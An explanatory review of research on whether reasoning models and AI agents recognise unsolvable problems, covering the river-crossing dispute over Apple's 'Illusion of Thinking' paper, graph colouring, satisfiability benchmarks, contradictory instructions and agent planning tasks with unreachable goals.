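Probably the best-known test of reasoning models on unsolvable puzzles was accidental. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper by six Apple researchers, reported that several models' accuracy on four kinds of puzzle fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. One kind was a river-crossing puzzle whose larger versions have no solution, so no answer to them could have earned a point. A critic replied that the models had lost points for recognizing this. The critic was right that these larger versions are unsolvable, but nobody appears to have published the answers that would show whether the models recognized it.

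### When the crossing is possible

N actors and their N agents want to cross from the left bank of a river to the right in a boat that holds k people. The boat can't cross empty, so someone has to row it back each time. On either bank and in the boat, an actor may never be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too, because each agent fears that a rival will poach the client.

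*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces the puzzle to a collection by the scholar Alcuin from about 800 AD. It became known as the puzzle of the jealous husbands, with wives in place of the actors and husbands in place of the agents. In a version from the late 1870s, which has missionaries and cannibals, only the numbers on each side matter.

The crossing is possible for up to three pairs with a two-seat boat, up to five pairs with a three-seat boat, and any number of pairs with a boat that has four or more seats.

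The four-seat case is easy. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Each actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody can break the rule. The method takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for a hundred pairs.

A three-seat boat holds only one whole pair. If a pair rows over and a pair rows back, nothing has changed, so the actors and agents have to travel separately for part of the way. Five pairs can do it like this:

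| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | 3 actors | 2 actors, 5 agents | 3 actors |
| 2, to the left | 1 actor | 3 actors, 5 agents | 2 actors |
| 3, to the right | 2 actors | 1 actor, 5 agents | 4 actors |
| 4, to the left | 1 actor | 2 actors, 5 agents | 3 actors |
| 5, to the right | 3 agents | 2 pairs | 3 pairs |
| 6, to the left | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 2 pairs |
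| 7, to the right | 3 agents | 3 actors | 2 actors, 5 agents |
| 8, to the left | 1 actor | 4 actors | 1 actor, 5 agents |
| 9, to the right | 3 actors | 1 actor | 4 actors, 5 agents |
| 10, to the left | 1 actor | 2 actors | 3 actors, 5 agents |
| 11, to the right | 2 actors | nobody | 5 pairs |

The seventh crossing is critical because it takes all the remaining agents off the left bank at once. If six pairs follow the same route, four agents are still on the left bank at that point, and the boat can't carry them all because it has only three seats.

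### Why six pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat

The failure of one route doesn't rule out another, so the most direct proof that the puzzle is impossible is an exhaustive search. The twelve people and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives at most 2¹³ = 8,192 placements. A computer can check them all almost instantly.

Efimova reduces the problem to a size that a person can check. If there are agents on both banks, every actor is with at least one agent, so the actor's own agent must be there too, and both banks hold only whole pairs. Between crossings, then, the agents are all on the left, all on the right, or split between the banks with every actor on the same bank as their own agent.

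Efimova then drops the names and keeps only the numbers, which turns the actors and agents into cannibals and missionaries. Any solution to the original puzzle also solves this simpler one, so if the simpler puzzle has no solution, neither does the original. With six pairs, the simpler puzzle has only 38 permitted positions, counting the position of the boat. She lists the 17 that can be reached from the start with a three-seat boat, and the goal is not among them.

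Her list shows a pattern that gives a short proof. When the boat is on the left, there are never more than two agents on the right bank. When the boat is on the right, there are never more than three. This is true at the start, when no agents are on the right, and no crossing can change it:

- **The boat leaves the left bank.** At least four agents are on the left, so at least one must stay behind. If some agents were already on the right, both banks hold whole pairs before and after the crossing. The boat must then carry exactly one pair, which raises the number of agents on the right from at most two to at most three. If no agents were on the right, the boat can bring at most three.
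- **The boat leaves the right bank.** If three agents are on the right, the other three are on the left. An actor who rowed back without an agent would land among other people's agents, so at least one agent has to be in the boat. That leaves at most two on the right. If there were only two or fewer to begin with, a departing boat can't increase their number.

The goal is to have six agents on the right, so no sequence of crossings reaches it. The argument doesn't hold for five pairs, because when two agents are on the right, only three are on the left, and the boat can carry all three.

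This is an invariant, like the one about cycles in Blocksworld, but it is harder to find. The goal doesn't look contradictory, and five pairs can reach it with the same boat. Because every crossing can be undone, a solver can go on making legal crossings forever without any sign that the goal is unreachable.

### What Apple tested and how it scored the answers

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles over mathematics benchmarks because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, and because models may have seen benchmark questions in training. They mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model answered every puzzle 25 times.

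The question described the actors, the agents, the boat and the rule, then asked how everyone should cross. The instructions before it said that the solution "must be a list of boat moves" and that the final answer had to include the complete list. They did not mention that a puzzle might have no solution.

A program then searched each answer for a list of moves, and a simulator ran the list. The simulator checked that the boat was not overloaded, that the passengers were on the same side as the boat, and that no actor was with another actor's agent unless their own agent was present. The answer was correct only if all 2N people ended up on the right bank. An answer explaining that the crossing was impossible would have had no list of moves that could pass, so it would have scored the same as a plan that broke the rules on the first crossing.

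The boat had two seats in puzzles with two or three pairs and three seats in puzzles with more. An appendix to the paper's original version mentions three seats for up to five pairs, and every puzzle up to that size has a solution. But the experiment evidently included larger puzzles, since Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper to restrict the river-crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs.

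A perfect solver would also have scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs. Its accuracy would stay at 100% up to five pairs and then drop to zero, the pattern that is supposed to indicate a collapse in reasoning. The scores for six or more pairs therefore provide no evidence about the models' abilities.

The models' real failures came on smaller puzzles that could be solved. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in eleven crossings, and typically made its first illegal move at about the fourth crossing. The same model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river-crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models had rarely encountered them in training. This is hard to believe for three pairs and a two-seat boat, which is the classic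 jealous husbands puzzle. AI researchers have used that puzzle and its missionaries and cannibals version as textbook illustrations since the 1960s. The models may not have recognized the puzzle when its characters were called actors and agents, but the study did not test this by changing the names.

One published chain of reasoning shows how unreliably Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own work, even with two pairs. The instructions included a list of moves for two actors and two agents to illustrate the format, and that list correctly solves the same puzzle. The model wrote a different plan, in which the third crossing put the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was absent. The rule forbids this, but the model then wrote that nobody had broken it.

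Earlier in the same chain, the model had made the opposite mistake three times, rejecting legal positions because it overlooked an agent who was present. A model that kept rejecting legal positions this way could call a solvable puzzle impossible, or correctly call the six-pair puzzle impossible for the wrong reason. This is only one example, and it comes from a solvable puzzle.

### Did the models recognize the impossible puzzles?

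*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and raised three objections. The first two mainly concern the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen argued that its longest solutions approached the limits on how much a model can write, and that the automatic scoring could not tell an inability to solve a puzzle from a decision to stop writing. His third objection, citing Efimova's proof, was that Apple had tested six or more pairs with a three-seat boat and counted these impossible puzzles as failures.

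He was right, as the proof above or a few lines of code can confirm, and scores on those puzzles can't support a conclusion about reasoning. But his objection doesn't explain the failures at three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

Lawsen went further and wrote that the models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he gave no evidence for this. His comment contains no model's answer to a river-crossing puzzle. The one model statement it quotes comes from someone else's test of the Tower of Hanoi, in which a model stopped listing moves to keep its answer short. Lawsen's own experiment also used the Tower of Hanoi. He asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This task has little to do with recognizing unsolvable puzzles, because the Tower of Hanoi is solvable by a known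 algorithm.

The scores also don't show how often models recognized that a puzzle was impossible. A model would have scored zero on the six-pair puzzle whether it called the puzzle impossible in all 25 attempts or produced 25 illegal plans and declared each of them valid, so the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The limited evidence from elsewhere suggests that many of the answers were invalid plans. o1-preview wrote full plans for most of the impossible Blocksworld goals, and showing that the six-pair puzzle is impossible takes a longer argument. But any estimate for this puzzle is a guess, because o1-preview was not among the models Apple tested, and some of those models may have been trained on the old result about couples and boats.

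Lawsen later described the comment as a joke that contained errors. Its second version already has some of that tone, crediting Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing and noting that Claude would have been first author if the site's rules had allowed it. It also corrects two mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi calculations. The earlier version had assumed that models write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, and it had misstated the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per move. After the correction, Lawsen acknowledged that most models had started to fail well before they reached the length limit. None of this affects the point about the boat, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the comment was serious.

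In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues respond that their core findings stand because the collapse begins at three pairs. They do not say that the larger puzzles were unsolvable. The response is a fair defence of the claim that these models failed on a small, solvable puzzle, but it leaves open what the models wrote about the impossible ones. Those answers were the only new evidence about unsolvability that the experiment could have provided, and if they were recorded, they would still be easy to score.

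### A replication with only solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts. The puzzles had 2 to 100 pairs and two to four boat seats, and the model attempted each puzzle ten times.

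Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, which can carry at most three pairs across under the puzzle's rules. The three-seat puzzles were harder. Those with four and five pairs required the most tokens, and the one with five pairs had the lowest success rate of all.

The contrast between 5 pairs and 100 makes sense given how the puzzles work. A hundred pairs need many crossings, but with four seats a solver can repeat the same two crossings almost to the end. With five pairs and three seats, that shortcut doesn't work, and the solver has to find the one moment when all the remaining agents can leave together. Success with 100 pairs shows that the model can follow a simple routine for nearly 200 moves without losing track. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do the kind of search that reveals when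 a crossing is impossible.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures Apple reported on this puzzle depended on unsolvable cases, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they changed both the model and the set of puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed at three pairs, so removing the impossible puzzles would not have prevented this failure. The replication does show that a different reasoning model from 2025 could solve small puzzles of this kind, so not all such models failed this early.

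The study can't show how Gemini 2.5 Pro responds to an impossible puzzle, since the model never received one. The test would not have penalized a program that always returned a plan, even for unsolvable problems. Any failed attempts at five pairs that falsely claimed no solution exists might have been informative, but the study reports only success and failure.

Puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat have no solutions, as the paper states in its description of the rule, but its discussion treats them as having many solutions that are long but fairly easy to find. The researchers hadn't run any such puzzles, so the mistake does not affect their measurements.

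Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also propose a more indirect sign of recognition. Like Shojaee and colleagues, they found that models often write less reasoning once a puzzle becomes too hard for them, and they interpret this as implicit recognition that the task is not feasible. But they base this interpretation on the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks, so a judgement that it was unsolvable would have been wrong. A drop in reasoning length at six pairs would therefore not show that a model had recognized that the boat made the puzzle impossible, because the model might just have given up, as it did on puzzles that can be solved.

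### What a fair test would require

Lawsen recommended that researchers check whether a puzzle has a solution before they test models on it. For river crossings, this check takes very little computation. The version that only counts people has 6N + 2 permitted positions for N pairs, so even a hundred pairs require a search of only 602 positions. Efimova proved that every solution to the counting version can be turned into one for named pairs, so this search correctly determines whether the named-pairs puzzle can be solved.

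Removing the unsolvable puzzles, as the Spanish researchers did, makes the accuracy scores meaningful but leaves no way to measure whether models recognize that a puzzle is impossible. It is better to keep these puzzles and count "no solution exists" as the correct answer. The prompt should allow that answer for every puzzle, solvable or not, and the scoring program should record it separately from other responses. A program that only searches for a list of moves may extract an abandoned attempt from a response that goes on to explain why the crossing is impossible.

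The solvability rule makes it possible to compare impossible puzzles with almost identical solvable ones. With three seats, five pairs can cross but six cannot, and with two seats, three pairs can cross but four cannot. The six-pair puzzle can also be compared with a version that has a fourth seat, which makes the crossing possible. A model that calls a puzzle impossible whenever it struggles would probably do so with five pairs as well as six, which would raise its false impossibility rate. The five-pair comparison is demanding because Gemini 2.5 Pro has difficulty with that puzzle.

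Even a perfect score on these questions would now be hard to interpret, because a newer model could give the right answer from memory. The rule was in print long before 2025, and the dispute over Apple's results has made this impossible case much better known. Asking for a proof would help only a little, since the proof is also published.

Small changes to the puzzle are more useful. Efimova notes that a version from 1879 adds an island in the river, which lets any number of couples cross in a two-seat boat. Six pairs with a three-seat boat and an island can therefore cross, but a model that merely repeats the rule would call the puzzle impossible.

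## How do reasoning models handle other puzzles and constraint problems that have no solution?

To solve a constraint problem, you give each variable a value without breaking any of the stated rules. The result is called an assignment. In a school timetable, for example, every class gets a room and an hour. Constraint problems have no actions, so nothing changes and order doesn't matter. Valmeekam and colleagues rank them as easier than planning. An assignment is only as long as the list of variables, so it is always quick to check, which is not true of every plan.

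As in planning, proving that no solution exists is the hard part, because a solver has to rule out every assignment. Constraint problems therefore test the same judgement as unsolvable planning problems, but without a long sequence of moves that could explain a failure. The prompts in the main tests also included an explicit question about whether a solution existed, unlike the Blocksworld and river-crossing prompts.

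### Four points and three colours

In graph colouring, the solver gets a set of points, some of them connected, and has to colour every point so that no two connected points have the same colour.

Suppose four points are each connected to the other three, and connected points must have different colours. The graph needs four colours, so the problem has no solution with only three, and checking all 3⁴ = 81 assignments confirms this. Removing the connection between points 1 and 2 makes the problem solvable. Six of the 81 assignments then work, each giving points 3 and 4 two different colours and points 1 and 2 the third.

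*Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tests models on colouring graphs of four to eight points with two to four colours. Nearly all the uncolourable graphs contain a group like the one above, where the points are all connected to each other and outnumber the colours by one. A few are impossible for a less obvious reason. For example, five points in a ring can't be coloured with two colours, because the colours would have to alternate and five is odd.

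One study tested two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, and four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on graph colouring. The prompt asked whether a colouring was possible and told the model to write "Impossible" if it was not. R1 missed almost none of the uncolourable graphs, and o1-mini missed few. The main exception for R1 was a set of seven-point graphs whose impossibility was less obvious, presented as a story about friends choosing shirts.

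This is far better than o1-preview's 27% on Blocksworld, but the models and problems differ, and "Impossible" is an easier answer to give when the prompt offers it. Heyman and Zylberberg also tried a prompt that told the model to colour the graph or say that this was impossible, instead of asking whether it was possible. Where this small change made a clear difference, the ordinary models mostly did worse on uncolourable graphs. The researchers did not try it on the reasoning models because of the cost.

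The reasoning models' more common mistake was to call a colourable graph impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg confirmed this with newer models in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025). They asked about 500 eight-point graphs, 306 of which could be coloured with four colours, presenting each graph five times in mathematical terms and five times as the story about shirts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, got more than 10% of the colourable graphs wrong in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the story version. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, made no mistakes in 2,500 attempts at the mathematical version and two in the story version. At lower effort it made many more.

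On the simplest problems, with four points and two colours, o3-mini at low effort made the opposite mistake in 5 of 115 attempts at the mathematical version, giving a colouring for an uncolourable graph.

### Connections that were not in the question

Many of the false "impossible" answers had a surprisingly simple cause: the model had added a connection to the graph.

One question in Heyman and Zylberberg's paper shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. It gives a graph with eight points, numbered 0 to 7, 21 connections and four colours. Points 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to one another and to both 5 and 7, but 5 and 7 are not connected. The graph can be coloured if 5 and 7 share a colour. A solver that mistakenly connects 5 and 7 has five mutually connected points and only four colours, so it can validly conclude that its altered graph has no colouring, even though the original does.

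Heyman and Zylberberg searched the models' reasoning, or the explanations given with their answers, for connections that the question did not list. They then checked whether adding those connections would make the graph uncolourable. The share of false "impossible" answers that the added connections could explain varied widely. The table gives two of the highest results and the lowest.

| Model and version of the question | False "impossible" answers | Answers that the invented connections would make correct |
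|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, mathematical | 39 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, story | 16 | 15 |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, mathematical | 143 | 17 |

Each model made 1,530 attempts at colourable graphs in each version, so these false impossibility rates are about 2.5%, 1% and 9%. The search probably missed some invented connections, so the last column is a low estimate.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that relied only on the answers. The invented connections tended to involve the last points on the list, and the most common one joined points 6 and 7, or George and Heather in the story. They generated 400 colourable graphs that lacked this connection and would become uncolourable if it were added. For comparison, they generated another 400 colourable graphs with the same number of connections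 but without this property. Almost every model made more mistakes on the first set. This is good evidence that the invented connections caused wrong answers and were not just added afterwards to explain them.

The models still made mistakes on larger graphs. With 12 points and six colours, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort were wrong at most a few percent of the time, mostly because they called colourable graphs impossible. They again most often invented a connection between the last two points.

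Ordinary models had made similar mistakes. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that when GPT-4 checked a finished colouring, it typically picked two points of the same colour and wrongly claimed they were connected.

Misreading explains these errors better than weak search does. In their first study, Heyman and Zylberberg had blamed weak search because the reasoning models made more mistakes on graphs that are hard to colour in one pass. But those graphs also tend to have more connections. When the researchers compared graphs with the same number of connections, o1-mini and R1 made fewer mistakes on the ones that were harder to colour in one pass, which the researchers could not explain.

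The invented connections also make the models' success on uncolourable graphs look a little less impressive. Adding a connection can never make an uncolourable graph colourable, so a model that invents connections will rarely miss an impossible problem. Some of its correct "impossible" answers may depend on a connection that does not exist. Heyman and Zylberberg found many responses with invented connections that did not end in a false "impossible", but they did not count how many of these correctly answered "impossible" for the wrong reason.

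### Logic formulas

Tests on logic formulas ask whether a set of conditions can all be true together. If so, the formula is satisfiable. Take these four conditions about a concert:

- Carol plays rock.
- If Carol plays rock, Bob plays jazz.
- If Bob plays jazz, Alice plays jazz.
- Alice does not play jazz.

The first two conditions require Bob to play jazz, and the last two forbid it, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This example takes one chain of deductions. In harder formulas, the solver has to assume a value, follow its consequences to a contradiction, then go back and try the other value, perhaps many times.

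Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, turned formulas into 2,100 short stories like this one and used a solver program to establish the correct answers. The prompt asked for either a solution or an explanation of why none exists. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conditions, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 both recognized 98.2% of the unsatisfiable ones. The hardest group has 31 to 50 conditions:

| Model | Unsatisfiable puzzles recognized | Satisfiable puzzles answered wrongly |
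|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 28.6% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 8.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 18.9% | 18.9% |

The middle column is the detection rate. The last column is the false impossibility rate, apart from any responses that gave no clear verdict. R1 recognized far more of the impossible puzzles than o4-mini did, but it also called far more solvable ones impossible. The two rates differ by 55 and 56 percentage points for these models, so they were about equally good at telling the puzzles apart. GPT-4o answered "unsatisfiable" equally often whether or not it was true, so its answers didn't help identify which of these puzzles were impossible.

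Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, made it harder to score well by favoring one answer. They paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a single small edit, such as adding or removing one "not". A model got credit only if it judged both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right half the time but earns no credit, and one that guesses at random earns credit for a quarter of the pairs on average.

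Most of the ordinary models answered "satisfiable" far too often. With 25 or more variables, they typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but the second figure is a weak estimate because most runs timed out and only about one in five finished.

GPT-5 did well with 50 variables when each condition offered only two alternatives. In that kind of formula, a solver can always find the contradiction by following chains of deductions, as in the concert example, without trying different values. This suggests that GPT-5 failed on the harder kind because of the amount of search required, not because it was reluctant to call a large formula unsatisfiable.

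Reasoning models also misread logic formulas. *SATQuest* (2025) describes cases in which DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B confused "or" with "and", or true with false. In one, a condition required at least one of two variables to be false, and R1 concluded that both had to be. This error makes the problem stricter, as an invented connection does, and could make a solvable formula look impossible. The paper gives only a few examples and doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

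Making a problem stricter can't lead a solver to mistake an unsatisfiable formula for a satisfiable one, however. That requires overlooking or loosening a condition, or not checking the proposed solution properly. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) suggests another reason for the mistake. Llama3-70B, an ordinary model that wrote out its reasoning, falsely claimed that unsatisfiable formulas were satisfiable in 80% of its responses. In its wrong responses, the model put less effort into looking for a contradiction than in its correct ones, and more into checking possible solutions and repeating itself. It was apparently still looking for a solution when it should have been trying to prove that there wasn't one. The experiment covered Llama and OLMo models, so it is unclear whether reasoning models fail in the same way.

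### Were the reasons correct?

When models correctly called a logic puzzle impossible, they usually gave a valid reason. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each explanation with a small set of contradictory conditions identified by a solver program. DeepSeek R1 correctly called 90.3% of the unsatisfiable puzzles impossible and gave a valid reason as well for 82.1% of all the unsatisfiable puzzles, so about nine in ten of its correct verdicts had a sound explanation. Across the five models the researchers checked, this share ranged from about 84% to 92%.

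"Satisfiable" verdicts were less trustworthy in this respect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly called 83% of the satisfiable puzzles solvable but gave a valid solution for only 46.1%.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which was correct in 93% of the cases people checked. The 7% error rate is almost as large as the share of verdicts with bad reasons, so the true share could be noticeably different. In some of the errors, GPT-4o had rejected a sound explanation.

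A convincing argument for impossibility can still start from a false premise, as the invented connections show. In graph colouring, the premise is often easy to check. If a model's proof relies on five points all being connected to one another, a reader can look for the ten connections in the question. The five points are a small certificate of unsolvability, but the proof fails if any of those connections is missing. An argument that works through many colourings is much harder to check by hand.

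### Familiar puzzles with an impossible twist

Most of the mistakes above can't be explained by models recalling the solution to a familiar puzzle and overlooking what has changed. The researchers generated the graphs and formulas at random, so there was no known solution to recall. Familiarity may still have had some effect. Several models made more mistakes when a graph appeared as a story about friends and shirts, perhaps because their training included more problems in mathematical language.

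A fairer test of recall would use a well-known puzzle that someone has made impossible. One candidate is the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of the 15-puzzle, although it is strictly speaking a planning problem. Parity makes half of its arrangements unreachable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that a model without special training on unsolvable problems recognized none of the unsolvable 8-puzzles, and that training raised this to only 15.8%. Without that training, the model recognized 69% of the unsolvable puzzles in Zebra Logic, where the solver works out from clues, for instance, who lives in which house.

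Recall might explain the difference, since the 8-puzzle is famous and has standard solution methods. But the difference could also arise because the parity problem that makes an 8-puzzle unsolvable is much harder to notice than contradictory clues, which eventually force a solver to put one person in two houses.

A variant of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle could show whether a model has missed a changed rule or fallen back on a familiar solution. In the original, a farmer has to take all three across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The familiar solution starts by taking the goat. If the wolf also eats cabbage, the puzzle is impossible, because whatever the farmer takes first, one of the two left behind will eat the other. A model that still starts with the goat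 has made one of the two mistakes, and asking it to list the rules before answering would help to tell which. If it lists the new rule correctly and takes the goat anyway, it probably didn't misread the puzzle.

A randomly generated maze with its exit walled off would be a useful comparison, because there is no famous solution to recall. If a model drew a path through a wall, that would suggest it had misread the maze or checked its answer poorly. It is also easy to prove that a small maze has no way out, because an exhaustive search is short.

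### What models give up when instructions contradict each other

People also give models impossible tasks by accident, for instance by adding an instruction that conflicts with the others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on 444 sets of writing instructions, each provably contradictory. One set forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". A program checked each response against every instruction in its set, and no response satisfied them all.

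When instructions directly conflicted, the models were consistent about which one they broke. Told to include certain words but avoid a letter those words contained, they included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. They nearly always obeyed a ban on digits and broke the instructions that called for numbers. When asked for sentences that alternate in length and also grow steadily longer, they mostly alternated the lengths or followed neither instruction.

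Vasileva interprets these results as priorities, such as preferring a concrete word to an abstract rule, but her data suggest a simpler explanation. In each conflict, the models followed the instruction that was easier for them, so they may have broken the other without comparing the two. When each instruction appeared alone, the models included required words 98% of the time but avoided a forbidden letter only 47% of the time. They avoided digits 99% of the time but wrote numbers that added up to a given total only 49% of the time. Alternating sentence lengths were also easier for them than steadily growing ones.

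The scores also don't show how often a model detected the contradiction. The program checked only whether the text followed each instruction, so a model that explained the conflict and then followed as many instructions as it could might score the same as one that broke an instruction without saying so. That explanation would be the most useful part of the response for the person who wrote the instructions.

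## Do agents that act step by step notice that a goal cannot be reached?

In nearly all the experiments so far, a model received a complete problem and returned a complete answer. In an agent, the model instead chooses one action, a program carries it out in an environment such as a simulated warehouse or a website, and the model sees the result before choosing the next action.

Acting step by step changes what it takes to recognize an unreachable goal. An agent can look around, so it may discover an obstacle that it overlooked in the description. It also gets feedback from failed actions, although these are only weak evidence that the goal is impossible. On the other hand, an agent can use all its steps on a goal it can never reach. It can also make a reachable goal unreachable, as when a van with just enough fuel for its deliveries takes a wrong turn. And when an agent stops, the user may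 see only a message that the job is done, with no plan to check.

### Ten unreachable goals among fifty tasks

In their October 2026 study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared planning in advance with acting step by step on the same tasks. They wrote ten tasks, two of them unsolvable, in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms), assigning web traffic to servers, and placing hospital patients in beds. The models read each task in plain English, and a PDDL model hidden from them determines whether each action is applicable, whether the goal holds, and whether any plan exists.

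In the offline version, a model returns either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". In the online version, an agent uses some tools to look up information, such as the current state or the list of actions with their preconditions, and another to carry out an action. It finishes by submitting a claim that it has reached the goal or that the goal is impossible. The instructions explain how to claim that the goal is impossible and warn that a single action with unmet preconditions ends the attempt. The researchers chose this rule because such an action could be dangerous in a real system. On the unsolvable tasks, an agent has 40 tool calls but doesn't know the limit.

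The online version should be no harder than the offline one. An agent can get everything in the offline description with four information calls, work out a full plan before acting, and then either carry out the plan or declare the goal impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent scores at least as well as the offline planner it imitates, provided the plan fits the budget, as every successful offline plan did. The environment therefore doesn't explain worse results online.

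The researchers ran four models with six ways of prompting offline and three agent designs online. The simplest design, ReAct, has the model write a short thought before each tool call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from earlier errors. The last design adds a critic, a separate call to the same model that approves or rejects each proposed action. Each combination attempted each task once, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

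Of the 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, 32 ended with a correct claim that the goal was impossible, a detection rate of 8.9%.

| Domain | Detected offline (48 attempts each) | Detected online (24 attempts each) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 | 2 |
| Gripper | 13 | 0 |
| Logistics | 1 | 0 |
| Server traffic | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital beds | 7 | 5 |
| All domains | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

In Gripper, models detected unsolvability only in the task where the robot can never pick up a ball. They did so in 13 of 24 offline attempts but in none of the 12 online attempts, a difference too large to be due to chance. The online agents had access to the same facts, but they chose one action at a time, and the obvious first action, picking up a ball, ends the attempt.

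Without this task, offline models detected only 9 of 216 unsolvable cases (about 4%), while agents detected 10 of 108 (about 9%). These numbers are too small to show that acting helps, but the overall offline rate depends heavily on one easy task. The models always missed Gripper's other unsolvable task, the only one with a locked room.

The Logistics task with no truck in the destination city is harder because the obstacle comes late. Trucks can't leave their own city, and aeroplanes fly only between airports. An agent can legally load the parcel, drive it to the airport and fly it to the right city before it finds that nothing can carry the parcel any further. The models also missed the other unsolvable Logistics task almost every time, and across both tasks they detected that the goal was unreachable in one of 72 attempts.

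In Blocksworld, o1-preview recognized 27% of impossible goals without being offered the option of calling a goal impossible. The four models in this study had that option but recognized no impossible goals in 48 offline attempts. Those attempts cover only two tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on impossible Blocksworld goals in general.

### How the missed attempts ended

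When the agents failed to notice that a goal was impossible, about nine in ten of their attempts ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. They seldom kept going until their budget ran out.

Illegal actions ended attempts at unsolvable tasks, but they also ended about two thirds of the attempts at solvable ones. Many of the missed cases may therefore reflect poor execution, with the agent failing before the impossibility mattered. For example, an agent that tries to unload a parcel from an empty truck fails for a reason unrelated to the missing truck in the next city that makes the task impossible. On the Gripper task, however, agents probably did run into the obstacle that made the task impossible.

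The agents also rarely checked the current state, although the instructions advised checking when unsure. An average attempt contained 5.8 actions but only 0.5 checks, and in 58% of the attempts in which an agent acted at all, it never checked. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents were overconfident, acting on beliefs they rarely tested. The critic did not help, and agents with one detected none of the unsolvable tasks. It judged proposals from the same history that the acting model had seen and couldn't query the state itself.

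The models that planned better also detected more unsolvable tasks, but they still missed most of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two stronger models, made 27 of the 32 detections, which is about 15% of their attempts at unsolvable tasks. GPT-4o did best on solvable tasks when it reasoned in writing before giving a complete plan, solving 77.5% of them, but it recognized only three of the ten unsolvable tasks this way. No combination of model and method recognized more than four.

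Models wrongly called a task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Of the 33 times they called a task impossible, they were right 32 times. That share is based on a single error, and it would be lower if unsolvable tasks were rarer than the one in five here.

The other two models were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. None of the four is a reasoning model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues excluded reasoning models because the prompting methods and agent designs they wanted to test were invented for ordinary models, and reasoning models already do some of what those methods add. The study shows that offering an "unsolvable" answer is not enough for models like these to notice that a goal cannot be reached. Reasoning models might do much better, since DeepSeek R1 recognised almost all uncolourable graphs when the question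 offered "Impossible" as an answer, but colouring a graph does not involve acting step by step.

### Missing tools and missing information

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, did test reasoning models on tasks that an agent should decline. Their June 2026 benchmark asks a model to plan how it would use a given set of tools, such as a web search or a mouse click, to do what a user wants. They started with 100 solvable tasks and made each one unsolvable in four ways:

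- **An unmeetable requirement.** The user asks for a change on a Steam store page but adds that a particular tool must verify it, and that this tool is out of service.
- **Missing information.** The user asks the agent to add "the bio prefix that I mentioned in our phone call" to a Twitter profile. The agent has no record of the call.
- **A missing tool.** The user wants to find the nearest open pizza place on Google Maps, but the researchers have removed the tool for clicking.
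- **A missing image.** The request depends on a screenshot or video that the researchers have removed.

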